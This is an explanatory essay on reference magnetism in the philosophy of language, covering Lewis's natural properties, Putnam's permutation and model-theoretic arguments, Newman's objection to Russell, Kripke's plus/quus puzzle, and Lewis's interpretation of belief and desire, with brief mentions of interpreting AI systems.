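# Reference magnetism: natural properties as a limit on deviant interpretations

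## What fixes the meaning of a word

Reference magnetism is a theory in the philosophy of language about what makes words stand for particular things. People's use of a language is compatible with a great many assignments of meaning to its words, most of them absurd. Reference magnetists hold that some candidate meanings are better suited to be meant than others because they correspond to real similarities among things. When two candidates fit a word's use equally well, the word has the better suited meaning, which is said to attract it like a magnet. The American philosopher David Lewis gave the theory its standard form in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists in 1980, though he was not a realist himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning*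 (2010), the combination of this idea with a principle of charity, on which speakers mostly say true things, has "some claim to being the most widely held view today".

### Names, predicates and interpretations

Names and predicates are enough to state the problem. A name, such as "London", stands for a single thing, its referent. A predicate, such as "is a city", has an extension, the class of things it applies to. An interpretation of a language assigns a referent to every name and an extension to every predicate. (Richer interpretations assign properties to predicates instead, for a reason given below.) The referents and extensions determine whether simple sentences are true or false. For example, "London is a city" is true on an interpretation exactly when the referent of "London" belongs to the extension of "is a city".

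In a world with just three objects, London, the Nile and Mount Everest, speakers could have three names, "London", "Nile" and "Everest", and two predicates, "is a city" and "is a river". On the sensible interpretation, each name stands for the object one would expect, "is a city" applies only to London, and "is a river" applies only to the Nile. But each name could stand for any of the three objects, which gives 27 ways to interpret the names. Each predicate could have any of eight classes as its extension, counting the empty class and the class of all three objects, which gives 64 ways to interpret the two predicates. This very small language therefore has 27 × 64 = 1,728 interpretations.

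The way speakers use the words rules out most of the interpretations. Suppose speakers accept "London is a city" and "Nile is a river", and reject the other four sentences that combine one name with one predicate. Fit is how well an interpretation matches facts like these. In this case, an interpretation fits perfectly if it makes the accepted sentences true and the rejected ones false. If "London" stands for Everest and everything else stays the same, the fit is poor because "London is a city" is false. Only six of the 1,728 interpretations fit perfectly.

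Five of the six interpretations are wrong. In one of these, "London" stands for the Nile, "Nile" stands for London, and the two predicates have swapped extensions to match, so every accepted sentence is still true. An interpretation like this, which fits all the use of a language but assigns plainly wrong meanings, is called a deviant interpretation. The permutation argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous, applies the same construction to languages of realistic size.

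### What a word means, and what makes it mean that

Deviant interpretations cause trouble for metasemantics, the study of why words mean what they do. A dictionary or an atlas can show that "London" does not mean the Nile, but it does not explain why. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with the plus sign. It is a fact of semantics that "+" means addition, and a claim in metasemantics that it does so because of the way a community uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an anthropologist who studies the table manners of a distant people. She might record their rules, or she might ask what it is about these people that makes them subject to those rules rather than others. A complete list of the rules would not answer the second question.

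Metasemantics asks what makes a name refer to a thing or a predicate apply to it. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) begins with a remark by Jerry Fodor that explains why many philosophers find this question pressing. According to Fodor, the physicists' completed catalogue of the basic properties of things may well include spin and charge, but it will not include "aboutness". If words really are about things, more basic facts must make it so.

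Some answers look for those facts word by word. A causal theorist of reference says that "London" refers to London because a chain of causes runs from the city to people's uses of the name, and then works upward from words to sentences. Interpretationists such as Lewis work in the opposite order. Williams describes their method as having two steps. They first collect the facts of use as a list pairing whole sentences with the conditions in which people utter them, or simply with "true" or "false". Then they select the best theory of meaning for that list, which is an interpretation of the entire language. A word means whatever the selected theory assigns to it. On this view, "London" refers to London because the theory that does best as a whole assigns the city to that name, and there is no separate link between the two to discover.

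Interpretationists disagree about what goes on the list. In Lewis's version, the entries come from conventions. Williams (2011) explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that if the members of a community have a convention of uttering "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white, the list pairs that sentence with the situations in which snow is white. A simpler version, global descriptivism, appears most often in arguments about deviant interpretations. Lewis introduced it with the example of a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other. The new name refers to whoever in fact did those things, or came closest to doing them. This works because the other words in the detective's theory already have meanings. Global descriptivism applies the same method to all words at once, so the right interpretation is whichever one makes our total theory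 true. That theory might be the sum of everyday platitudes or, in Putnam's version, the ideal science at the end of inquiry. Lewis did not think global descriptivism was the whole truth about reference. He used it as a simplified model to study a difficulty that his more elaborate account shares.

The method does not require speech. In Lewis's treatment of thought, the facts to match are the causes and effects of a person's inner states. For example, a state that counts as an intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. Chalmers applies the project to AI systems, using facts about a network's computations instead of facts about a brain to work out the system's goals and its beliefs about the world. Whether a system counts as having beliefs depends on how strict the interpretationist is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, on which anything interpretable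 as having beliefs has them, from a supplemented version that adds further conditions. On the pure version, even a thermometer may have beliefs. Daniel Dennett avoids this by requiring that attributing beliefs and desires to a system explain it better than treating it as a mere physical object or artifact does.

The second step depends on what "best" means. If fit alone determines which interpretation is best, the speakers in the three-object world have six interpretations tied for best, and there is no fact about which of the three objects "London" names. Something besides fit has to count. Lewis looked for it in the things that words are about, specifically in a difference between kinds of property.

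### Abundant and natural properties

For Lewis, a property is a class of things, and to have the property is to belong to the class. The classes include possible things as well as actual ones, so the property of being a donkey is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. This matters because predicates that differ in meaning can share an extension. Suppose, as in W. V. Quine's example, that every animal with a heart has kidneys and every animal with kidneys has a heart. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" then apply to the same actual animals, but the properties differ because a merely possible creature with a heart and no kidneys has only the first.

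For any class of things, however arbitrary, there is a property of belonging to it. In the three-object world, London and Everest share a property that the Nile lacks, that of belonging to the class that contains just those two. The real world has an enormous number of these "abundant" properties, and Lewis thought that only an infinitesimal minority of them could be specified in English or in the brain's own code. Abundant properties, in his phrase, "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or completely unlike, share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others, so we can't tell whether two things are alike from the bare fact that they share a property.

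Lewis therefore singled out a small elite of properties, which he called natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other in some respect, and natural properties are the ones that bear on what things can cause. The perfectly natural properties are together enough to describe the world completely. Lewis expected physics to discover what they are, and his provisional examples were mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. Other properties are natural to varying degrees. Lewis ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, the class of green things lower, and far below all of these the countless miscellaneous classes, whose members have nothing in common except membership.

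Individual things differ in the same way. Lewis considered the single scattered object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He granted that it exists and that he had just referred to it, but it is a mess, unlike a cat. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly at the edge of Lewis's cat Bruce, but not at the edge of the cat-shaped parcel of air and dust that trails a few steps behind Bruce.

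The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests that "arbitrary" is a better opposite of "natural", in this sense, than "artificial" is. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, although people made neither property. Those who use the notion also take it to be objective, so that the first property would have been more natural even if no intelligent life had ever evolved. Some philosophers disagree and think that the ranking only reflects human interests, which we then mistake for a feature of the world. If they are right, naturalness cannot play the role Lewis gave it, because he wanted a constraint that comes from the referents rather than from us.

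Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its definition. One property is more natural than another if its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties has a smaller description length, which is the number of symbols or bits needed to specify something in a stated language. Lewis admitted that cats and pencils are a long way from quarks by this measure, but he argued that the chains of definition leading to really miscellaneous classes are far longer. The scoring of whole interpretations builds on this measure.

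### Grue

The best-known unnatural property is grue, which Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s for a puzzle about prediction. Given some future time t, a thing is grue if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A thing does not have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller inspects today is grue because it is green, and a sapphire that stays in the ground until after t is grue because it is blue.

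The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* presents Goodman's puzzle through a gemologist whose notebook records that every emerald so far has been green. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. If t is still in the future, every emerald in the notebook is also grue. The notebook therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two hypotheses conflict about the first emerald examined after t. Goodman argued that "grue" is not a rigged word merely because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner, "bleen", by swapping green and blue in the definition of "grue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so the form of the two vocabularies gives no reason to prefer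 either.

The same property raises a problem about meaning. An interpretation on which "green" applies to all and only grue things agrees with the ordinary interpretation about every object that anyone has inspected so far. But speakers also accept sentences about things nobody has inspected, such as "the grass on unvisited islands is green", so an interpreter who wants to fit all the use must reinterpret other words to compensate. Lewis thought that an interpreter could generally make up for one wrong assignment with another.

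Goodman broke the symmetry between green and grue by appeal to history. People have made many predictions with "green" and next to none with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched. Lewis thought the difference lay in the things themselves. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, whatever words people have used, so an interpretation that assigns greenness is better, other things being equal, than one that assigns grueness. Other considerations can outweigh naturalness, since philosophers use the word "grue" and it means grue. *Lewis on magnetism* describes the correct interpretation as the one that best balances making the sentences speakers accept true with giving their words objectively natural referents. Lewis uses "eligibility" for how well an interpretation does on naturalness.

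A related problem arises for artificial agents, though its literature developed separately. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum picture of the world, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Its goal is now undefined until someone supplies a bridge from the old picture to the new one, and more than one bridge may be possible. Can a preference for short definitions in natural terms single out the right meaning of a word when use cannot, and could it also single out the right bridge for the values of an AI whose picture of the world changes?

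## How shuffled interpretations keep every sentence true

Three objects can be arranged in six ways, counting the original arrangement, so exactly six interpretations fitted the use of "London", "Nile" and "Everest" perfectly. Each comes from the sensible interpretation by shuffling the objects and reassigning names and predicates together to match. The same method works for any language and any number of objects, and the permutation argument relies on this. Williams notes that Hartry Field and Donald Davidson used versions of the argument in the 1970s.

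### The proof with three people

Suppose a world contains three people, a, b and c, named "Ann", "Ben" and "Cal". Ann and Ben run but Cal does not, so the extension of "runs" on the ordinary interpretation is {a, b}. A permutation is a rule that sends each object to an object, so that every object has exactly one object sent to it. Let the permutation φ send a to b, b to c, and c to a.

Moving each name along φ makes "Ann" stand for b, "Ben" for c and "Cal" for a. If "runs" kept its old extension, "Ben runs" would become false, because c does not run, and "Cal runs" would become true. But the extension can move along φ as well. Since φ sends a to b and b to c, the new extension of "runs" is {b, c}, and the sentences regain their original truth values.

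| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ann runs" | a is in {a, b} | b is in {b, c} | true |
| "Ben runs" | b is in {a, b} | c is in {b, c} | true |
| "Cal runs" | c is not in {a, b} | a is not in {b, c} | false |

Relations work the same way. If Ann and Ben both envy Cal, then "envies" ordinarily applies to the pairs (a, c) and (b, c). After the shuffle it applies to (b, a) and (c, a), and "Ann envies Cal" is still true because "Ann" now refers to b and "Cal" to a. "Exactly two people run" also stays true, since applying φ to an extension does not change how many members it has.

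On the shuffled interpretation, "runs" applies to a person x when the person that φ maps to x runs, so whether it applies to b depends on whether a runs. It applies to c, who does not run, and not to a, who does. Every sentence of the language still keeps its truth value.

Williams gives the proof for any collection of objects. Think of a predicate as standing for a function f, which takes each object in the extension to "true" and every other object to "false". Let φ be any permutation of the objects. If a name N ordinarily refers to a, let it refer to φ(a) instead. If a predicate P ordinarily stands for f, let it stand for f ∘ φ⁻¹, the function that first undoes the shuffle and then applies f. "N is P" is then true on the new interpretation exactly when

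f(φ⁻¹(φ(a))) = true.

Since φ⁻¹ undoes φ, φ⁻¹(φ(a)) is a. The condition therefore reduces to f(a) = true, which is the condition for "N is P" to be true on the ordinary interpretation.

Longer sentences also keep their truth values. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, and those have not changed. "Everything is P" is true on the new interpretation when f(φ⁻¹(y)) is true for every object y. As y runs through all the objects, so does φ⁻¹(y), so the condition is the same as before. If every object has a name, each permutation produces a different interpretation, so a world of ten objects has 3,628,800 interpretations that fit equally well.

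The new interpretation can even use different objects. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, describe a more general recipe called the Push-Through Construction. It pairs the original objects one to one with the members of any other collection of the same size, which could be a collection of numbers, and carries all the extensions across.

In an appendix to his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, which Williams cites, Putnam extended the proof to languages that talk about possibility. The proof therefore still applies if predicates stand for properties in Lewis's sense, which have merely possible members as well as actual ones. One example in the book reinterprets "cat" and "mat" separately for each possible world. If a world contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" applies there to cherries and "mat" to trees. If it has a cat on a mat but no cherry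 on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats as usual. In all other worlds, they apply to things that are never on one another. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same worlds as before, so a record of the circumstances in which people accept the sentence would fit both interpretations.

### From shuffled words to theories that cannot be false

After the shuffle in the permutation argument, every true sentence is still true and every false one is still false. But if fit is all that counts, there is no fact about which thing a name stands for. Davidson was willing to accept this. Williams is not, and thinks the most persuasive objection is that such radical indeterminacy would damage deductive reasoning. Lewis also rejected it, although he accepted moderate indeterminacy. For example, when Newton's followers wrote "mass", they may have referred equally to two quantities that later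 physics distinguishes. Those two quantities have much in common, unlike cats and cherries.

Putnam's model-theoretic argument has the more ambitious conclusion that a good enough theory cannot be false. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, used it against "metaphysical realism", the view that the world is as it is independently of how we represent it. On this view, even a theory that passes every possible test might be false. For instance, we might all be brains in a vat whose experiences mislead us completely. The argument has five steps.

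1. Take an ideal theory T. It is consistent and complete, it predicts every observation correctly, and it is as simple and elegant as anyone could wish. Leave open whether it is true.
2. Assume that the world has infinitely many parts and that, according to T, there are infinitely many things.
3. Because T is consistent, it has a model, which is a collection of objects together with an interpretation on which every sentence of T is true. Models of T exist in every infinite size, so choose one with exactly as many objects as the world has parts.
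4. Pair each object in the model with one part of the world, and carry the extensions across.
5. The words of T now stand for parts of the world, and every sentence of T is true.

A realist will object that this is not the intended interpretation. Putnam asks in reply what "intended" could mean here. The interpretation agrees with every observation and makes the ideal theory true, and he could find nothing in our use of words that would count against it.

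In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) treated observation in more detail. He supposed a set of all the things and events that people can observe, and a fixed list of correct verdicts on which of them are red, or hard, or touching. Any model of the ideal theory will contain a stand-in for each observable thing. One can replace each stand-in with the observable thing itself and adjust the extensions to match. The resulting interpretation gets "red" right for everything anyone could see, but leaves a word like "electron" free to stand for almost anything. If the fixed verdicts concern only a person's sensations, then "cat" and "dog" are also free to stand for almost anything.

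Lewis thought the argument needed much less machinery than this. He wrote that it depends mainly on the fact that "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory". The first "almost" excludes worlds with too few things, and the second inconsistent theories. A consistent theory has a model, and any copy of that model with the same pattern of extensions satisfies the same sentences. Such a copy can be built from the objects in any world that has enough of them.

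*Why the Causal Theory of Reference Fails to Immunize Metaphysical Realism* (Lampronti, 2024) shows how easily reinterpretation can make a theory true, using a theory that consists of the single sentence "the Earth is flat". If "the Earth" stands for the Earth and "is flat" applies to nothing, the theory is false. It becomes true if "is flat" applies to the Earth. It also becomes true if "the Earth" stands for a frisbee and "is flat" applies to the frisbee. The same method works for theories with millions of sentences, though it requires more bookkeeping.

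This becomes a problem only if we add global descriptivism, on which any interpretation that makes our total theory true counts as right. Since there is nearly always such an interpretation, our total theory would nearly always be true. We could be mistaken about the world as a whole only by contradicting ourselves or believing in more things than there are. Lewis pointed out that this reasoning does not require the theory to be ideal. A community whose total theory included a flat Earth would also be right, provided the theory was consistent. He suggested that Putnam may have had in mind a forward-looking version of global descriptivism, on which our words get their referents from the improved theory that inquiry would eventually reach. Only on that version would the argument apply specifically to ideal theories.

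Lewis took the absurdity of the conclusion as a refutation of global descriptivism. He thought the view might be part of the truth about reference, but that there had to be some further constraint. He said that if we are unlucky in our theorising, this constraint must be able to rule out every interpretation that makes our theory true. A constraint that only chose among those interpretations would settle what "London" names, but it would still be as hard as before for our theory to be false.

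The argument is often associated with the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, the starting point of *Models and Reality*. The theorem concerns theories in first-order logic, where "all" and "some" range over objects but not over collections of objects. If such a theory has an infinite model and a vocabulary that can be listed, it has models of every infinite size. Standard set theory includes Georg Cantor's proof that no list, even an infinite one, can contain all the real numbers. Yet by the theorem, set theory has a model whose objects can be listed. These results are consistent because the list lies outside the model, but Putnam concluded that neither axioms nor measurements can fix what "set" means.

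Lewis argued that the theorem adds little outside mathematics. It means that an infinite world does not have to match the theory's model in size, since any infinite size will do. But no realist's main worry was that we might have picked the wrong infinity, and it would already be incredible if an ideal theory could be mistaken only about the number of things. Lewis also endorsed Robert Farrell's complaint that Putnam had no right to assume, as the theorem requires, that the meanings of "all", "and" and "not" were already fixed. The permutation proof does not need the theorem, since it works in a world of three people.

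### Newman's objection to Russell

The central idea predates the theorem's fame among philosophers. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the unperceived part of the world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explained structure with a map of who knows whom in a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line joining any two who are acquainted. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people. Newman argued that, on Russell's view, we can claim only that some relation gives the world a certain structure W. But some relation gives structure W to any collection with the right number of members, because any set of pairs counts as a relation. So Russell's claim about the world amounts to a claim about how many things it contains.

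Newman also considered and rejected what is in effect the magnetist's reply. Russell might have said that the relation in question is "real", whereas an arbitrary set of pairs is a "fictitious" relation that holds between things only because they are on the list. Newman answered with an example of four events named a, α, β and γ. Suppose the fictitious relation links a to each of the others and links no other pair. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same pairs, and it is not a mere list. Requiring the relation to be real in this sense therefore excludes too little. The defender then has to distinguish important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no criterion for doing so when the relations hold among things nobody has perceived. Importance would have to be one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world, which he thought absurd.

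More than fifty years later, Lewis's perfectly natural properties came very close to what Newman had found absurd. Lewis's appeal to physics supplies the criterion that Newman said was missing, though only for those who agree that physics discovers which properties are natural. Newman's further objection is harder to answer. Even if we had a class of important relations, we would need evidence that there are structures none of them produces, because otherwise the restriction would exclude nothing. Likewise, restricting interpretations to natural properties makes error possible again only if those properties cannot be made to fit every consistent theory. Lewis claimed only that a fit is no longer guaranteed.

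### Is a constraint just more theory?

The obvious way to resist Putnam is to add a constraint on interpretation. Causal theorists would say that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause our use of the word. Putnam replied that this proposal only adds sentences about causes to the total theory. Those sentences are just more theory, because they can be reinterpreted like all the others. Unless what Putnam called "metaphysical glue" already attaches "causes" to one definite relation, these sentences cannot fix what any word refers to.

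To see how the reply works with the three people, suppose the speakers add the sentence "every name refers to the person whose christening started its use". In fact, a's christening started the use of "Ann". If we shuffle the people as before but leave the names in place, "refers to" relates "Ann" to b. The expression "the person whose christening started the use of" shifts in the same way, so it also relates "Ann" to b. The new sentence is therefore true, even though "Ann" still stands for the wrong person.

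Lewis answered that this mistakes what a constraint is. The constraint is that "Ann" has to stand for the person whose christening actually started its use, not that the sentence about christenings has to be true on the right interpretation. That person is a, but the shuffled interpretation assigns b, so it fails however many sentences about christenings it makes true. Michael Devitt had made the same point earlier in defence of causal theories, and Lewis applied it to naturalness. A deviant interpretation can easily make "the referents of our words are eligible" true by assigning something odd to "eligible", but it cannot make the members of a miscellaneous class really resemble each other.

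Putnam can ask the same question again. Lewis has just used the words "really did start", and these must refer determinately to describe one constraint rather than another. If Lewis explains their reference by the same constraint, he seems to beg the question, and if he cites a new one, he faces the same challenge again. Lewis admitted that nobody can win a debate under these rules, but he thought this was a fact about debates. The same rules let a sceptic defeat anyone who claims to know that there is an external world, or that contradictions are never true. Someone who loses the debate may still have described the right constraint, in words that refer determinately because of it.

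This seems right, but it does not support naturalness in particular. Lewis's distinction removes an argument that no constraint could ever work. His positive reason for thinking there is one is that Putnam's conclusion is plainly false, and he said we could be confident of this whether or not we ever find out what the constraint is. A causal constraint would pass the test equally well, as would one that favoured shuffled interpretations, if there were any reason to believe in it.

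Lewis also identified a better motive for Putnam's reply. Because language is a human creation, it is natural to think that our words refer as they do because we decide how they will refer. Any constraint on reference would then hold only because we had laid it down in speech or thought, so it would be part of the total theory after all. Putnam endorsed the premise, writing, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." Lewis thought the main lesson of the paradox was that this premise is false, and that what we say and think settles neither what we refer to nor how reference gets settled.

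Putnam allowed an exception that supports Lewis: philosophers who believe in a mysterious power of grasping things directly can escape his argument, although he found their view unscientific. Lewis could not see why grasping his cat Nana with "noetic rays" would work better than ordinary contact, such as holding her in his hands. If every account of a constraint is just more theory, so is the account of grasping. But if grasping escapes because it works whether or not we have stipulated that it should, a causal or natural constraint can escape for the same reason.

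Lampronti defends Putnam with a dilemma: the causal theory of reference is either an empirical theory, whose terms can be reinterpreted, or magic in disguise. But the first half of the dilemma shows only that the theory's sentences have deviant interpretations. To conclude that causes do not constrain reference, Lampronti must also assume that they could do so only through the truth of those sentences. Lewis and Devitt reject that assumption.

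Putnam's own solution was to adopt Michael Dummett's view that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it. Speakers who understand their language this way do not need an interpretation to connect it to the world, and "'cat' refers to cats" is trivially true. However, the ideal theory can then no longer be false. Putnam later gave up some of the assumptions behind this view. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he wrote that the argument contained no mistake but rested on assumptions, nearly universal in philosophy since Descartes, that we ought to reject. He added that his critics had never questioned them either.

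In *Putnam's Paradox: Metaphysical Realism Revamped and Evaded* (1997), Bas van Fraassen questioned a presupposition of the debate, arguing that the paradox arises only when we treat our own language as if it were foreign. If we cannot describe the things in the world, we cannot specify any interpretation that assigns them to our words, deviant or otherwise. If we can describe them, we can also say that any interpretation that does not assign the cats to "cat" is wrong. We therefore need no metaphysics of natural classes. Van Fraassen conceded that this does not help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, because they do not already understand it.

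That concession matters a lot to interpretationists, who ask why any language, including ours, has the meanings it has. An English speaker can reject the shuffled interpretation with complete confidence and still not know what makes it wrong. Van Fraassen thought the remaining questions, about how people introduce words and pass on their use, were empirical ones for scientists. If each generation's new words got their referents properly from the words already in use, he saw no further question about how language as a whole came to refer. Lewis thought there was one, because the explanation at each stage takes the reference of the older words for granted.

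Button and Walsh noted in 2016 that many philosophers had criticised the "just more theory" reply, and they found it easy to see why. Suppose there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and a permutation sends every cat to a cherry. They argue that if causation does fix reference, reinterpreting the word "causation" to suit the cherries is simply a misinterpretation and has no philosophical significance.

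Button and Walsh think the reply is more threatening in mathematics. Cats plausibly have something to do with our use of "cat", but the number 27 does not cause anyone to say "27". Stronger axioms do not obviously help. Richard Dedekind proved that all the "full" models of a certain theory of arithmetic share a single structure, where a model is full if the theory's talk of all collections of numbers really covers every such collection. But a sceptic can ask what fixes the meaning of "every collection", and here there is no causal link to point to. Stewart Shapiro proposed that "27" refers to a particular place in the abstract structure of the natural numbers. Button and Walsh object that the rival candidates are abstract too, and that it is not clear why our words should refer to Shapiro's places instead.

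## Plus, quus and the content of thought

Shuffled interpretations give every sentence its correct truth value. Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* presents a puzzle about deviant interpretations that give some sentences the wrong truth value, yet speakers' use of the language still does not rule them out. As Sud explains in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, these interpretations agree with the correct one only about the sentences that speakers are in a position to use. Kripke found the puzzle in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later remarks on following rules but did not vouch for it as Wittgenstein's own view, so philosophers often attribute it to a fictional "Kripkenstein".

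### The sceptic's challenge

Suppose that every number Jones has ever added is smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "+" she has always meant a different function, called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum Jones has done, so her past answers fit both. If she meant quus by "+", then 5 is the answer consistent with her past use.

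The sceptic admits that this is a wild hypothesis. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and he asks her to say which. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, he lets her cite anything about her behaviour or her mind, and he grants that her memory is perfect. So he is asking what fact makes it true that she meant plus, rather than how she can be sure that she did. He talks about the past only because he and Jones need words with settled meanings to hold the conversation. If nothing made "+" mean plus yesterday, nothing does today, and the same problem arises for whether "green" means green or grue.

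Jones might reply that she learned a method for adding, rather than guessing a function from examples. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles and y marbles, puts them together and counts them all. But she has counted only finitely many heaps, and the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Any further instruction Jones gives will consist of words or symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret too.

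Kripke holds that a reply to the skeptic must identify the fact that makes it true that Jones meant plus, and must show why she ought to answer 125, rather than why she happens to.

### Dispositions

A popular proposal is that Jones means plus because of what she is disposed to say. If someone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have said 125. This rules out quus as defined above, but Kripke's sceptic can change the definition. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The new quus agrees with plus for all the numbers she can handle and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions are finite, so they fit both functions.

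The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts how the debate continued. Simon Blackburn pointed out that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. Perhaps Jones is likewise disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would still be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but nobody concludes from this that she has the ability to be world champion.

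People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We would say that she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing some other function. Jared Warren suggested in 2020 counting only the dispositions people have when they are clear-headed, and not drunk or exhausted. On his account, Jones means plus if, in such conditions, the share of her answers that differ from the sum tends towards zero as she does more problems. The encyclopedia entry objects that a person who meant some function like quus could have the same disposition, in which case most of her clear-headed answers would be wrong. It doubts that anyone could describe the conditions so as to exclude this without mentioning what the person means.

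Kripke also objects that Jones's dispositions determine what she will say, not what she should say. Philosophers still dispute whether meaning involves any "should" beyond the fact that some uses of a word are correct and others are not. The objections from finiteness and error do not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

### Simplicity

Plus has a simpler definition than quus, which needs a special clause for large numbers. When two scientific hypotheses fit the data equally well, it is reasonable to prefer the simpler one, so it may seem reasonable to conclude that Jones meant plus.

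Kripke thought that this appeal to simplicity misunderstood the sceptic. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses if there is a fact they are about. Physicists rely partly on simplicity because they cannot observe electrons directly, but a being who could observe them would not need to. The sceptic grants Jones full access to the facts about herself. He claims that her meaning plus is not among them, and a reason for preferring one hypothesis does not create the missing fact. Kripke added that Jones knows immediately that 125 is the answer that accords with what she meant, without treating "I mean plus" as the best explanation of her past behaviour.

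Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, gave up the search for a fact that makes it true that Jones means plus rather than quus. He proposed that we may say she means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough. Lewis thought that there was such a fact and that the sceptic had overlooked part of it.

### Addition wins by default

Lewis thought the naive answer to Kripke was correct. To add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, while to "quadd", as he put it, is to do something different. Nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do something different, so she intends to add. This answer requires instances of adding to be objectively alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, and Lewis used natural properties to explain that likeness. He held that quadding is less natural than adding, "worse by a disjunction", though adding is not perfectly natural and quadding is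 not perfectly unnatural.

The sceptic looked for a positive fact about Jones that favours plus and found none. On Lewis's view, Jones does not need one. If nothing about her favours either interpretation, she intends to add, because addition is more natural than quaddition. She does not even need a disposition to add large numbers, and Lewis allowed that she might put her homework aside and complain that the problems were too hard. A person can intend to quadd, but it takes effort. Someone could explicitly decide, for example, to tease philosophers by taking up quaddition from tomorrow. Her decision would then fit badly with the interpretation on which she intends to add, and this could outweigh addition's advantage in naturalness.

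For Lewis, naturalness is part of what makes a property the content of a thought. He did not offer it as evidence of what Jones meant. That would have invited Kripke's objection, since such evidence requires a fact about what Jones meant. Lewis also denied that people happen to think mostly about natural properties and that interpreters should assume they do. Both ideas suppose that something else has already settled what people think about.

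Lewis compared this with his account of laws of nature. Many true generalisations are accidents, but on his account a law is a generalisation that belongs to the best system of truths about the world, the one that best combines simplicity with information. We do not discover separately that laws tend to belong to simple systems, because belonging to the best system is what makes a generalisation a law. Likewise, a property is the content of a thought because a high-scoring interpretation assigns it, and naturalness contributes to the score.

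This answers Kripke's objection to simplicity, but only if content depends on naturalness. Natural properties make things similar and figure in laws, and Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that applies both to them and to functions on numbers. Sud notes that Lewis counted the activity of adding as natural, not the function. But adding in one's head and adding on an abacus have little in common physically, and a description general enough to cover both will probably have to mention the function.

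Self-knowledge raises another difficulty. Jones normally has authority about what she means, but not about which properties are natural. Lewis can partly answer this. If naturalness makes her "+" mean plus, it also does so when she says "by '+' I mean what '+' has always meant in my sums", so she can report her meaning truly without knowing anything about naturalness. It is less clear that this justifies her in answering 125. Carla Merino-Rajme argued in 2015 that Lewis may have found a fact that picks out plus but cannot explain why Jones ought to follow it.

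### Beliefs and desires that fit the same behaviour

Lewis treated quus as one example of a problem about a person's whole mind. We work out what people believe and want from what they perceive and do, and he argued that these facts are compatible with absurd interpretations.

In his simplified model, an interpretation of a person consists of two functions, C and V. Each applies to possible worlds, which are complete ways for things to be. C gives each world a probability, and represents how the person forms beliefs in response to evidence. V gives each world a score for how much she would like it to be actual, and represents her basic values. After she receives evidence E, her degree of belief in each world w is C(w | E), its probability given E. The desirability of an action B is then the average score of the worlds in which she does B, weighted by how likely they are:

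desirability of B = the sum, over all worlds w, of C(w | B and E) × V(w).

C and V fit the person if, whatever evidence she received, she would end up doing something at least as desirable as any alternative.

Two worlds are equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Fit depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the average score within the group. An interpreter can therefore swap both the probabilities and the scores of two equivalent worlds without loss of fit.

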